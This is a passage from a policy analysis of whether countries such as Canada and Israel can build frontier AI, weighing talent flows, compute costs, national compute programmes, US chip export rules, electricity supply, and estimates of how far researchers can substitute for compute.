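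The sale of Element AI in Montreal was a bigger setback because Canadian institutions had tried to build it into a national champion. Jean-François Gagné, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the company in 2016, and it raised more than US$250 million. Its investors included Quebec's public pension manager and the provincial government. Element AI planned to sell AI products to large companies but found few lasting customers. In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it for about US$230 million, less than its investors had put in. ServiceNow kept many of the researchers and wound down most of the customer business.

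In this case, control moved to California, though most of the people stayed in Montreal. Canada's government can review any foreign purchase on national-security grounds, but the broader test of whether a sale benefits Canada applied only to much larger deals. For private American buyers, the threshold at the time was more than C$1 billion. A state that wants to keep a small laboratory therefore needs to act before a sale, for instance by holding shares that carry a veto, or be willing to use its security powers on a company that may be running out of money.

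ServiceNow's researchers and the company Hugging Face went on to jointly lead the project that released StarCoder, an open-weight programming model, in 2023. Training its 15.5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of what GPT-3 used three years earlier. The project therefore gave its engineers experience of training models, but not at frontier scale.

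### Working at home for an American company

Researchers can also work for an American company without leaving their own country. Domestic talent counts include them, but their managers abroad decide which projects get money and chips. The local office may have considerable scientific freedom, but it rarely has the authority to train and release a frontier model by itself.

DeepMind's Edmonton office shows how little say a host city has in whether a foreign-owned laboratory stays. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, opened the office in 2017 to work with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues at the University of Alberta. It closed the office in early 2023, when its parent company was cutting costs. Sutton kept his university post, so Edmonton still had its best-known researcher after the laboratory that had formed around him closed.

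American companies in Zurich compete for the same researchers. OpenAI announced an office there in December 2024 after hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich team. About six months later, all three left for Meta. Neither move would have changed a count of Swiss talent, because the researchers already lived in Switzerland and went from one American-owned employer to another.

Israel has hosted American research centres for longer. Intel opened a chip-design centre in Haifa in 1974, and Microsoft chose Israel in 1991 for its first research and development centre outside the United States. Much of Israel's contribution to frontier AI is now in hardware. In 2015 Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs, which designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, whose equipment links the chips in large clusters. Israeli engineers thus design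 hardware that is central to frontier development, although Amazon and Nvidia decide who can buy it.

The host government can regulate the office, restrict exports of technology developed there, and give the staff a reason to join a domestic company. If it presses too hard, though, the parent company can move the work elsewhere.

### Pay and access to compute

Higher pay is an obvious reason to work for an American company. According to the consultancy BCG, foreign AI workers in the United States earn on average twice what competitors offer in countries such as Canada and Israel, excluding bonuses and shares. The comparison doesn't adjust for seniority or the cost of living. If American companies hire mainly the strongest candidates, some of the gap reflects differences between the workers rather than what the same person could earn in each place.

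Compute also attracts researchers because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a researcher without access to a large cluster can't find out whether an idea matters at the frontier. Data on compute per researcher are scarce, but budgets give a sense of the difference. OpenAI spent about US$5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. All spending on AI research and development in Ontario, including external research funding, came to C$796 million in the year to March 2026, according to the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26*. At recent exchange rates, OpenAI spent more than eight times as much on research compute as Ontario's companies and universities spent on all AI research and development.

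Private investment per researcher gives a rough comparison across countries. Dividing Stanford HAI's investment totals for 2025 by the number of authors and inventors gives about US$1.3 million per person in the United States, US$690,000 in Israel and US$136,000 in Canada. A few very large deals dominate the American figure, and companies spend much of the money on things other than research. Even so, Israel's figure is about five times Canada's, which suggests that a shortage of private capital explains more of Canada's difficulty than of Israel's.

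The disadvantage also sustains itself, because engineers learn to run very large training jobs by working on them, and only a few companies have big enough clusters. An ambitious graduate in Toronto therefore has a reason to move even if a local employer matches the salary. A government can close a pay gap with grants, but it would also need a large enough cluster to offer that experience.

### The researchers who stay or return

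Canada's institutes report better retention. The Vector Institute states that 91% of its AI graduates build their careers in Ontario. Its earlier summary, for a year with the same headline figure, defines the measure more narrowly. Twelve months after finishing a recognised AI programme, 92% of graduates were in work or further study in the field, and 91% of those in work had stayed in Ontario. Together, these figures mean that at most about 84% of graduates were working in the field in Ontario, and fewer if any had gone on to further study. The 91% covers only graduates in work, so it wouldn't count someone who left for a doctorate at Stanford as a loss.

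This doesn't contradict the tax data. The Vector programmes mostly train master's students for local employers, and twelve months is a short time. The 77% figure covers computing graduates of highly ranked universities after three years. Neither figure shows who owns the employer, so a graduate in Google's Toronto office counts as retained.

Statistics Canada also found that retention had improved. Three years after graduation, 65% of international science and technology students from the class of 2018 filed Canadian tax returns, up from 51% for the class of 2010. Among Canadians the rate rose from 87% to 90%. But companies created 5,813 AI jobs in Ontario in the year to March 2026, 66% fewer than the year before, according to the Vector Institute. New jobs paying at least C$85,000 for graduates of AI-related programmes fell by 58% to 2,371. That is still about two for every new master's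 graduate, though people with other degrees also compete for them.

Some experienced people move to Canada. Colin Raffel, who helped develop the T5 language model at Google, chose the University of Toronto over American universities. In an interview for Toronto Global, which promotes investment in the city, he cited the lower cost of supporting doctoral students and federal programmes that match grants from industry. Cohere's Aidan Gomez is the best-known founder to have returned to Canada after working at Google.

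American companies' branch offices can also pass knowledge to local students and companies. Sanja Fidler, a co-founder of the Vector Institute, is both a professor in Toronto and Nvidia's vice president of AI research, so her students can learn from someone inside the leading chip company. Raquel Urtasun ran Uber's self-driving research laboratory in Toronto, and in 2021 she founded Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, in the same city. It is unclear whether this benefit outweighs the loss of the professors and engineers whom the branches hire away, because nobody can know which companies those people would otherwise have started.

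Canada's 2025 federal budget included money to attract more than 1,000 top researchers. If they resembled the people in Zeki's data, they would offset nearly twelve years of net losses at the 2025 rate. A smaller group with experience of very large training runs could matter more to a frontier project, but American companies pay the most to keep such people.

### Do these countries mainly supply American laboratories?

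Canada and Israel each have a net loss of well under 1% of their AI specialists a year, while Switzerland has a net gain. Most Canadian computing graduates still live in Canada three years after finishing, including most of those from the best universities. The claim that these countries lose much of their AI talent is therefore wrong for the AI workforce as a whole.

The claim is more plausible for the most accomplished researchers trained in Canada. In 2022 slightly more of them worked in the United States than in Canada, but the American share was below half and may have been based on seven people. This evidence supports little more than the conclusion that the United States is the main foreign destination for Canada's best researchers. For Israel, the evidence supports a small net loss of AI specialists and a large American presence in chip and network design, but it doesn't show where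 most of the country's AI graduates work.

The claim might still hold if it includes people who work for American companies in their own country. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all employ researchers or engineers in at least one of these countries, and these employees may be a large share of the people most useful to a frontier project. To find out, a government could ask large AI employers how many research staff they have and where their parent companies are based. The answers would be a better guide to the country's prospects than another ranking of researchers per head.

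A general shortage of researchers is unlikely to keep Canada from the frontier. A team of 300 would be about 1% of the AI authors and inventors already living there. Recruiting enough people who have run very large training jobs would be harder, and they have little reason to come unless Canada also has a cluster that can handle such jobs.

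## Costing the compute and checking who controls it

A cluster large enough to train frontier models would cost billions of dollars, and most of that money would go to American suppliers. The buyer would also need a large electricity supply and, depending on American export rules at the time, permission from the US government.

### What a frontier run costs

The largest training run with a detailed public estimate is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about US$500 million in 2023 dollars. The cost estimate spreads the price of the cluster over its working life and counts only the part that covers the run, so the owner needed far more money at the start. The same method gives estimates of US$40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and US$800,000 for Israel's Jurassic-1 in 2021.

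A final training run at the frontier probably costs between US$1 billion and US$3 billion, though the leading developers haven't published the cost of their largest runs of 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, while its older cost data show 2.4-fold growth. Extending these two rates from Grok 4 gives between US$1.7 billion and US$3 billion for December 2026. Informal estimates put the compute behind the largest 2026 models below the trend, at a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost just over US$1 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation.

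### What the leading laboratories hold and how they use it

The latest comparable figures for whole companies are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
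| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 36% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The world total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months.

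These holdings have since grown. OpenAI has committed about US$50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly US$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with US$433 million in all of 2023.

Only a small part of this compute goes to final training runs. Experiments take more because researchers have to test many ideas and most of them fail. Suppose a team runs 200 tests, each with 2% of the compute of the final run. Together, the tests use four times as much compute as the final run. Full-sized models that perform poorly and are never released add to that total.

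Serving a model takes more compute than training it because serving continues for as long as people use the model. Each token takes a third as many operations to serve as to train on, so serving overtakes training once the model has served three times as many tokens as it trained on. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that point after serving 45 trillion. OpenAI has around a billion users. If each used 1,000 tokens a day, they would reach 45 trillion in 45 days, and a model that reasons at length can use 1,000 tokens on one question. Serving also tends to use chips less efficiently than training.

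OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic are US$4.1 billion for research and development and US$2.7 billion for serving. If final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they account for about 5% of a leading laboratory's total compute. A state could avoid most of the serving cost by building a model that few people use, but it would then have no revenue to pay for the next one.

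### Canada's programmes

Canada's C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy dates from the 2024 federal budget. The OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) lists C$705 million for a public supercomputer, up to C$700 million to draw private investment into data centres, and C$200 million for existing public systems. Most of the rest of the C$2 billion went to a fund that pays part of Canadian companies' computing bills. The private-investment funding includes C$240 million for Cohere to use a data centre run by the American company CoreWeave.

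The supercomputer is the part most like a national cluster. ISED, the federal industry department, offers up to about C$890 million over seven years to design, build and operate it, according to ISED's *Program guide*. If the whole sum went on chips at US$40,000 per H100-equivalent, it would buy about 16,000 of them, less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The actual number will be lower because the money also has to cover seven years of running costs.

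Applications closed on 1 June 2026, and the winner must aim to offer substantial service within 18 months of signing. If the agreement is signed at the end of 2026, meeting that goal would mean a working machine by mid-2028. According to New Space Economy, an online publication, the government's own target is 2031.

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a broader plan, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The full text, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, estimates that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 and expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of it. Prospective partners have proposed 850 megawatts for the sovereign share by 2030, with room to grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The strategy also adds C$700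 million to the fund for computing bills, bringing it to C$1 billion.

The federal budget of November 2026 added a promise to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts. Scott (2026) explains in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* that part of the problem is credit. Banks won't lend to a data-centre builder until it has long-term customers, and the builder prefers a rich foreign company to a Canadian start-up that may fail before the contract ends. The government could pool the start-ups' orders and guarantee payment. This would cost it much less than building the centres itself, but it has not settled the details.

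The best-known private project belongs to Bell, the telecommunications company. In May 2025 it announced Bell AI Fabric, a group of six data centres in British Columbia with a planned capacity of up to 500 megawatts, powered mostly by hydroelectricity. Only four of the centres, totalling 66 megawatts, had firm dates. Two 7-megawatt sites in Kamloops and Merritt would come first, followed by two 26-megawatt sites in Kamloops in 2026 and 2027. The other two centres, which accounted for more than 400 megawatts, were still in planning. The first site was to use chips from Groq, an American company whose processors run finished models but don't train them. In June 2026, Bell, Cohere and two other Canadian companies agreed to build more domestic infrastructure, according to Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026).

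| Project | Size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI data centres in Canada | about 300 MW | available now |
| Canadian public supercomputer | at most 16,000 H100-equivalents, by the sum above | applications closed in June |
| Bell AI Fabric, British Columbia | up to 500 MW | 66 MW scheduled by 2027, the rest in planning |
| Bell, Saskatchewan | 1,200 MW | planned |
| Partnerships in the June strategy | 850 MW by 2030 | proposed |
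| Budget 2026 pledge | 500 MW | financing under design |
| Israel's national supercomputer | about 8,000 H100-equivalents or fewer | open since late 2025 |

Adding the Canadian plans together could double-count capacity, because Bell's sites could count towards the government's targets. The firmest figure is the 300 megawatts, which Scott takes from the consultancy BCG. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, 300 megawatts would support about 275,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a respectable cluster if one developer had all of it, but it is spread across many owners and customers. Lockwood's *Canadian sovereign AI* describes one provider, Denvr, with a cluster of 128 servers, or about 1,000 chips at the usual eight per server. Another, Hypertec, has promised up to 50,000 chips.

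MacMillan, in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, calls the original C$2 billion plan an infrastructure investment rather than a sovereignty strategy and objects that it has no measurable criteria for success. The June strategy partly addresses the lack of criteria by setting targets in megawatts. But those targets don't show whether any single Canadian developer will get enough chips at one time for a large training run.

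### Israel's programme

Israel has spent far less public money. Its national AI programme entered a second phase in September 2024 with a budget of 500 million shekels up to 2027. That brought the programme's total to about 1 billion shekels, or somewhat under US$300 million at the time, which has to cover research, training and government use of AI as well as compute.

In January 2025, the Israel Innovation Authority chose Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, for the national supercomputer. The state is contributing 160 million shekels of a planned 500 million, and researchers and start-ups get access at reduced prices. Nebius opened its data centre in Modi'in in October 2025 and said it would hold 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Each has about the computing power of 2.3 H100s, so the full site would have the equivalent of about 9,000 H100s. It would draw less than 10 megawatts.

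The programme promised 16,000 petaflops, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If this refers to ordinary 8-bit operations, it equals about 8,000 H100s. If it refers to the less precise operations that manufacturers often advertise, which chips perform faster, the national share of the site would be much smaller. Even at 40% of full speed on all 9,000 H100-equivalents, repeating the training of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would take about ten weeks. A single user of a shared national facility is unlikely to get all of them for that long.

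Nvidia employs thousands of people in Israel and has substantial computing capacity of its own there. Its Israel-1 machine, announced in 2023, has 2,048 H100s. Israeli engineers use it to develop Nvidia's products, but the Israeli government cannot assign any of the machine's capacity to a domestic developer.

### What US$5 billion would buy

Suppose that a government put US$5 billion, about C$7 billion, into a single cluster. That is three and a half times Canada's original compute strategy. At US$40,000 for each installed H100-equivalent:

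US$5 billion ÷ US$40,000 = 125,000 H100-equivalents

This is 0.7% of the world total of 17.1 million in the AI Index, and about 7% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, the share is now closer to 0.25%.

The price is reasonable for the kind of equipment in use in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs US$38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI had about 917,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, which gives US$41,000 each, including the building and power equipment. Newer chips should cost less for the same work, since performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Another year at that rate would cut the price to about US$27,000 and raise the number of H100-equivalents to 185,000. But buyers in 2026 faced a shortage. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30% during the year,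 and ISED warned applicants for the supercomputer that chip prices had increased significantly.

If all 125,000 worked on one training run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of full speed:

125,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This matches the estimate for Grok 3, released in early 2025, and is slightly below the one for Grok 4. It is about a third of the informal estimates for the largest models of 2026. If frontier training compute has instead grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, which is Epoch AI's growth rate, the largest runs now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the example uses less than a tenth of that.

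The calculation uses the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers. Many developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed. With 8-bit training and the same utilisation, the total would be 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The assumed 40% utilisation may be optimistic, however. For the Chinese companies they studied, Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% in pre-training and much less in reinforcement learning, although those companies used chips with weaker memory and network connections.

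Renting would be far cheaper for one run. The example uses 300 million chip-hours, which would cost US$450 million to US$900 million at US$1.50 to US$3.00 an hour. For the price of the cluster, a government could rent enough compute for at least five such runs. However, it would need a supplier willing to set aside 125,000 linked chips for just over three months, and suppliers prefer customers who sign for years. Scott quotes Ali Asaria of the Canadian company Transformer Lab as saying that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price."

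The example also leaves out most of what a frontier developer does:

- Experiments and serving. If the cluster's time were divided in OpenAI's proportions, final runs would get about 5% of the year, or 18 days. They would total about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than Google's Gemini Ultra used in 2023.
- Staff. An older study by Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model and energy for 2–6%.
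- Data, security, repairs and runs that fail.
- The next cluster. If spending had to grow 3.5-fold a year to keep up, the US$5 billion would become US$17.5 billion in the second year and US$61 billion in the third.

The last item is the most serious problem for the idea. Canada could raise US$5 billion once, and so could Israel, Switzerland or Singapore if they gave it enough priority. None of them has planned for the third-year sum of about C$86 billion. If a slowdown stopped the frontier from advancing, however, the same cluster could train one model for two or three years and reach 10²⁷ FLOP or more.

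A small state would have difficulty buying chips because larger customers have already ordered most of the output, not because total production is too low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, sixteen times the number in the example.

### Who could switch the compute off or redirect it

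Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. The company denies that its chips contain a remote "kill switch". In a dispute with Nvidia, a state's existing cluster would probably keep working, but the state would lose new deliveries, spare parts and software updates. At the recent rate of improvement, a rival spending the same amount three years later would get more than three times the compute, so a cluster without new supplies would soon be obsolete for frontier AI development.

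Canada's supercomputer programme tries to limit this dependence. ISED requires applicants to show that a foreign party could not easily cut off access on its own, and that Canadian experts can inspect changes to the machine's software. It accepts that the components may come from abroad, so these conditions protect the machine once it is running but do not secure its replacement.

A cloud operator has more immediate power because it can close an account. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence had used its cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, without an order from the American government. A close alliance between two governments therefore doesn't guarantee access to a private company's computers.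 Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Owners can also redirect compute for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2026, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models. Anthropic pays up to US$15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second centre. If a parent company will lease out its own developer's cluster for that much, a Canadian or Israeli tenant can expect to lose its place when its contract ends, unless it can match the price. Investors with a majority or a veto could force a similar decision on a domestic owner.

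Ottawa now subsidises computing more heavily when the provider is Canadian-owned. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reports new rules for the C$1 billion fund that helps pay computing bills. The fund now covers up to 80% of the cost if Canadians own and run the provider, make its decisions in Canada and keep the data there, and up to 50% if the provider is a Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. It previously covered 67% in both cases.

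A customer pays 20% of a Canadian provider's bill and 50% of a foreign one's, so the Canadian provider can charge two and a half times as much before it costs the customer more. This is strong support for Canadian owners, but some of the subsidy may go into higher prices instead of more compute. The rules don't address who makes the chips. By the same ownership test, Israel's national supercomputer would count as foreign because its provider, Nebius, is Dutch.

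### American export rules

American law applies to chips made in Taiwan because their designers and manufacturers use American technology. The US Commerce Department can therefore require a licence for an Nvidia chip that never passes through the United States.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It sorted the world into three groups. Canada was one of 18 allies that could buy chips with few restrictions. Israel, Switzerland and Singapore were in the middle group, where each country had a quota. The third group, which included China and Russia, was largely shut out.

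Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 it is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the quota came to about 50,000 H100s. The cluster in the US$5 billion example would have been two and a half times the quota for Israel or Switzerland, but legal for Canada.

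A country could double its chip quota through an agreement with Washington. Small orders were exempt, and a company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Approved American cloud companies could place up to 7% of their AI compute in any one country of the middle group without using that country's quota. The rule thus made it easier for Israel to host a large American-owned data centre than to own a large data centre itself.

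The rule never took full effect because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. This left American policy based on the controls of October 2022 and October 2023, which require a licence to send advanced chips to China and more than forty other countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. Canada, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore are not on that list of countries, so their own companies can generally buy the chips without a licence or a quota. In the largest change of early 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to consider some exports to China case by case.

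Singapore gets closer scrutiny than the other three because so much trade passes through it. Customers there accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its sales. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. American officials worry that such channels supply China, and a future rule against smuggling could also slow legitimate Singaporean orders.

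The short history of the diffusion rule is as relevant to planning a cluster as the current rules. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, while the American executive changed its treatment of Israel, Switzerland and Singapore twice in four months. Canada was safe under both versions, which is an advantage, but it too has no legal claim to future chips.

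### Electricity, land and war

Canada's main physical advantage is electricity. The country generates most of its power from hydroelectric and nuclear plants, has plenty of land, and needs less energy for cooling than a hot country. The June strategy aims to double grid capacity, and the 2026 budget proposes another C$52 billion towards this by 2050 (Reevely, *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050*, 2026). The Churchill Falls and Gull Island projects in Labrador alone would add 14,000 megawatts (Digital Journal, *Canada puts $10B behind landmark $70B electricity build*, 2026).

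Cheap power doesn't make a cluster much cheaper, however. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs US$38 billion to build and equip, and US$0.9 billion a year to operate, including electricity. A developer most needs a large grid connection soon, and Canada's advantage there depends on the province. In 2025, British Columbia decided to limit new supply for AI projects to 300 megawatts every two years and to make companies compete for it. Bell's full plan for the province is larger than that, although Bell may have secured part of its supply earlier.

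The US$5 billion cluster would be easier to power. At OpenAI's ratio it needs about 136 megawatts, less than half of Canada's present AI capacity. Canada could find power for one cluster of that size well before its new dams are finished. Keeping up with the frontier for several more years would take gigawatts, and the slow growth of the grid would then become a constraint.

Israel has much less room for large data centres. Its grid has no large connections to neighbouring countries, and its peak demand is roughly 16 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would use the equivalent of about 6% of that. Land near Tel Aviv is expensive, while the emptier south needs new transmission lines. Most of Israel's electricity comes from gas, much of it from a few offshore fields. During the war with Iran in June 2025, the government shut two of the three main fields as a precaution, and an Iranian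 missile strike forced the Haifa oil refinery to shut down.

Developers save their progress regularly during training, so a power cut sets them back hours or days. A missile strike on the cluster could destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips, and lenders and insurers will set their terms accordingly. An Israeli company can avoid this risk by training in a foreign data centre, as AI21 could when it rented chips in a public cloud. The company then depends on a foreign owner and government to keep the machines available.

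## Testing whether researchers can make up for missing compute

These costs apply if a newcomer needs about as much compute as the leaders. A country with excellent researchers might hope to need much less, because a better training method gets the same result with fewer operations.

### The case for ideas, and the reply

Between 2019 and 2026, better methods made it about 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Small groups found some of the most important methods. The Montreal paper on attention had three authors and the transformer paper had eight. In principle, a team that found the next idea of this kind could match a competitor with a hundred times as many chips.

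Researchers would need a very good idea to make up for missing compute. Apertus, the Swiss national model, used about one-eightieth of the compute of the largest known run of its time. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for pre-training to a third each year. At that rate, an 80-fold saving would take the entire field four years (log 80 / log 3). The highest estimate they cite, which also covers post-training, is tenfold a year, and would shorten this to just under two years. The Swiss team would have to make all this progress alone and keep it secret, because improvements that everyone adopted would leave the 80-fold gap unchanged.

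Sceptics doubt that a team with few chips could get that far. Testing ideas takes compute. When an idea works, rivals with more chips learn about it from a paper, a released model or a new recruit, and apply it on a larger scale. Leading companies can also keep their advances private. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether models trained with little compute eventually catch up, accepts that such secrecy could delay this considerably but not prevent it, as long as the field shares some of its progress.

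### A model of research with two inputs

Economists can state this disagreement precisely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this equation for the speed at which a company's algorithms improve:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms, and φ determines whether past progress makes the next advance easier or harder. K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, and the function F combines K and L into research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work when many people search at once. θ sets the scale.

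The dispute is about F, for which Whitfill and Wu use a standard form:

F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing compute fairly well. If it is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other. At zero, the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

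Suppose both inputs have equal weight and a laboratory has 100 units of research labour but only 4 of compute. When σ is 2, the formula becomes (½√K + ½√L)². When σ is 0.5, it becomes 2 / (1/K + 1/L).

| | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort at the start | 36 | 7.7 |
| After doubling the researchers | 65 (up 81%) | 7.8 (up 2%) |
| After doubling the compute | 41 (up 14%) | 14.8 (up 93%) |
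| Labour needed to match a rival with 100 units of each input | 324 | no amount is enough |

In the left-hand column, the laboratory could match its rival by roughly tripling its staff. In the right-hand column, its research effort could never exceed 8, even with unlimited researchers, while the rival's is 100.

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) matters much less to a rival company that has plenty of both. If the rival doubled its researchers, its effort would rise by 46% under one value of σ and 33% under the other. Leading laboratories can therefore do well without knowing σ, but a talent-rich smaller state's strategy depends on it.

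### Estimates from the laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. If chips become cheaper relative to salaries, a company will buy a lot more compute per employee if it can easily replace people with compute, but will hardly change the mix if it needs both in fixed proportions. σ is the slope of the relationship between relative prices and compute per employee.

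Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are good substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments it could support at close to frontier scale, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

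The results differ because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. As chips became cheaper, the companies bought so much more compute that labour's share of their spending fell, as happens when a cheaper input replaces a more expensive one. But frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell, so a near-full-scale experiment became more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

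The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The ratio also conflicts with Wu's later work with Denain, in which final runs took the smaller share. The baseline estimate is unstable too. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and falls below 1, to 0.89, when compute prices are calculated differently.

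The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A government could ask its own laboratories the same question before deciding whether to spend more on research chairs or computing hardware.

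How far researchers can make up for missing compute depends largely on whether tests on small models predict results in large ones. If they do, a laboratory with few chips can try many ideas this way and save its compute for the best.

### Do good ideas show up in small experiments?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report discouraging evidence on whether researchers can make up for missing compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed one well-known improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

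Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM, too, is partly a Swiss idea, since its co-inventor Jürgen Schmidhuber worked in Lugano. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimate that the switch to an early form of the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

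By one estimate, improvements between 2012 and 2023 together made large training runs about 3,360 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Small models gained less than 100-fold. Developers with large clusters therefore gained much more from the same published ideas.

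These results also mean that talent is harder to use without large amounts of compute. An idea that would save a lot of money at frontier scale may look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test. A team with 1,000 chips could discard an idea as important as the transformer because it never tested the idea at a scale large enough to show the benefit.

The extrapolation is long, however. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters, against 70 billion for Apertus, and the study doesn't cover the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation, that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Researchers with few chips do have a reason to look, and a method that helped small training runs much more than large ones would narrow the gap even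 after every rival had copied it. Nobody has shown that such a method exists for models of frontier quality, but this is the most promising kind of idea for a country with many researchers and little compute to pursue.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Developers' skill matters far more below the frontier. Microsoft and Nvidia, the two most efficient developers, each achieved what small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match.

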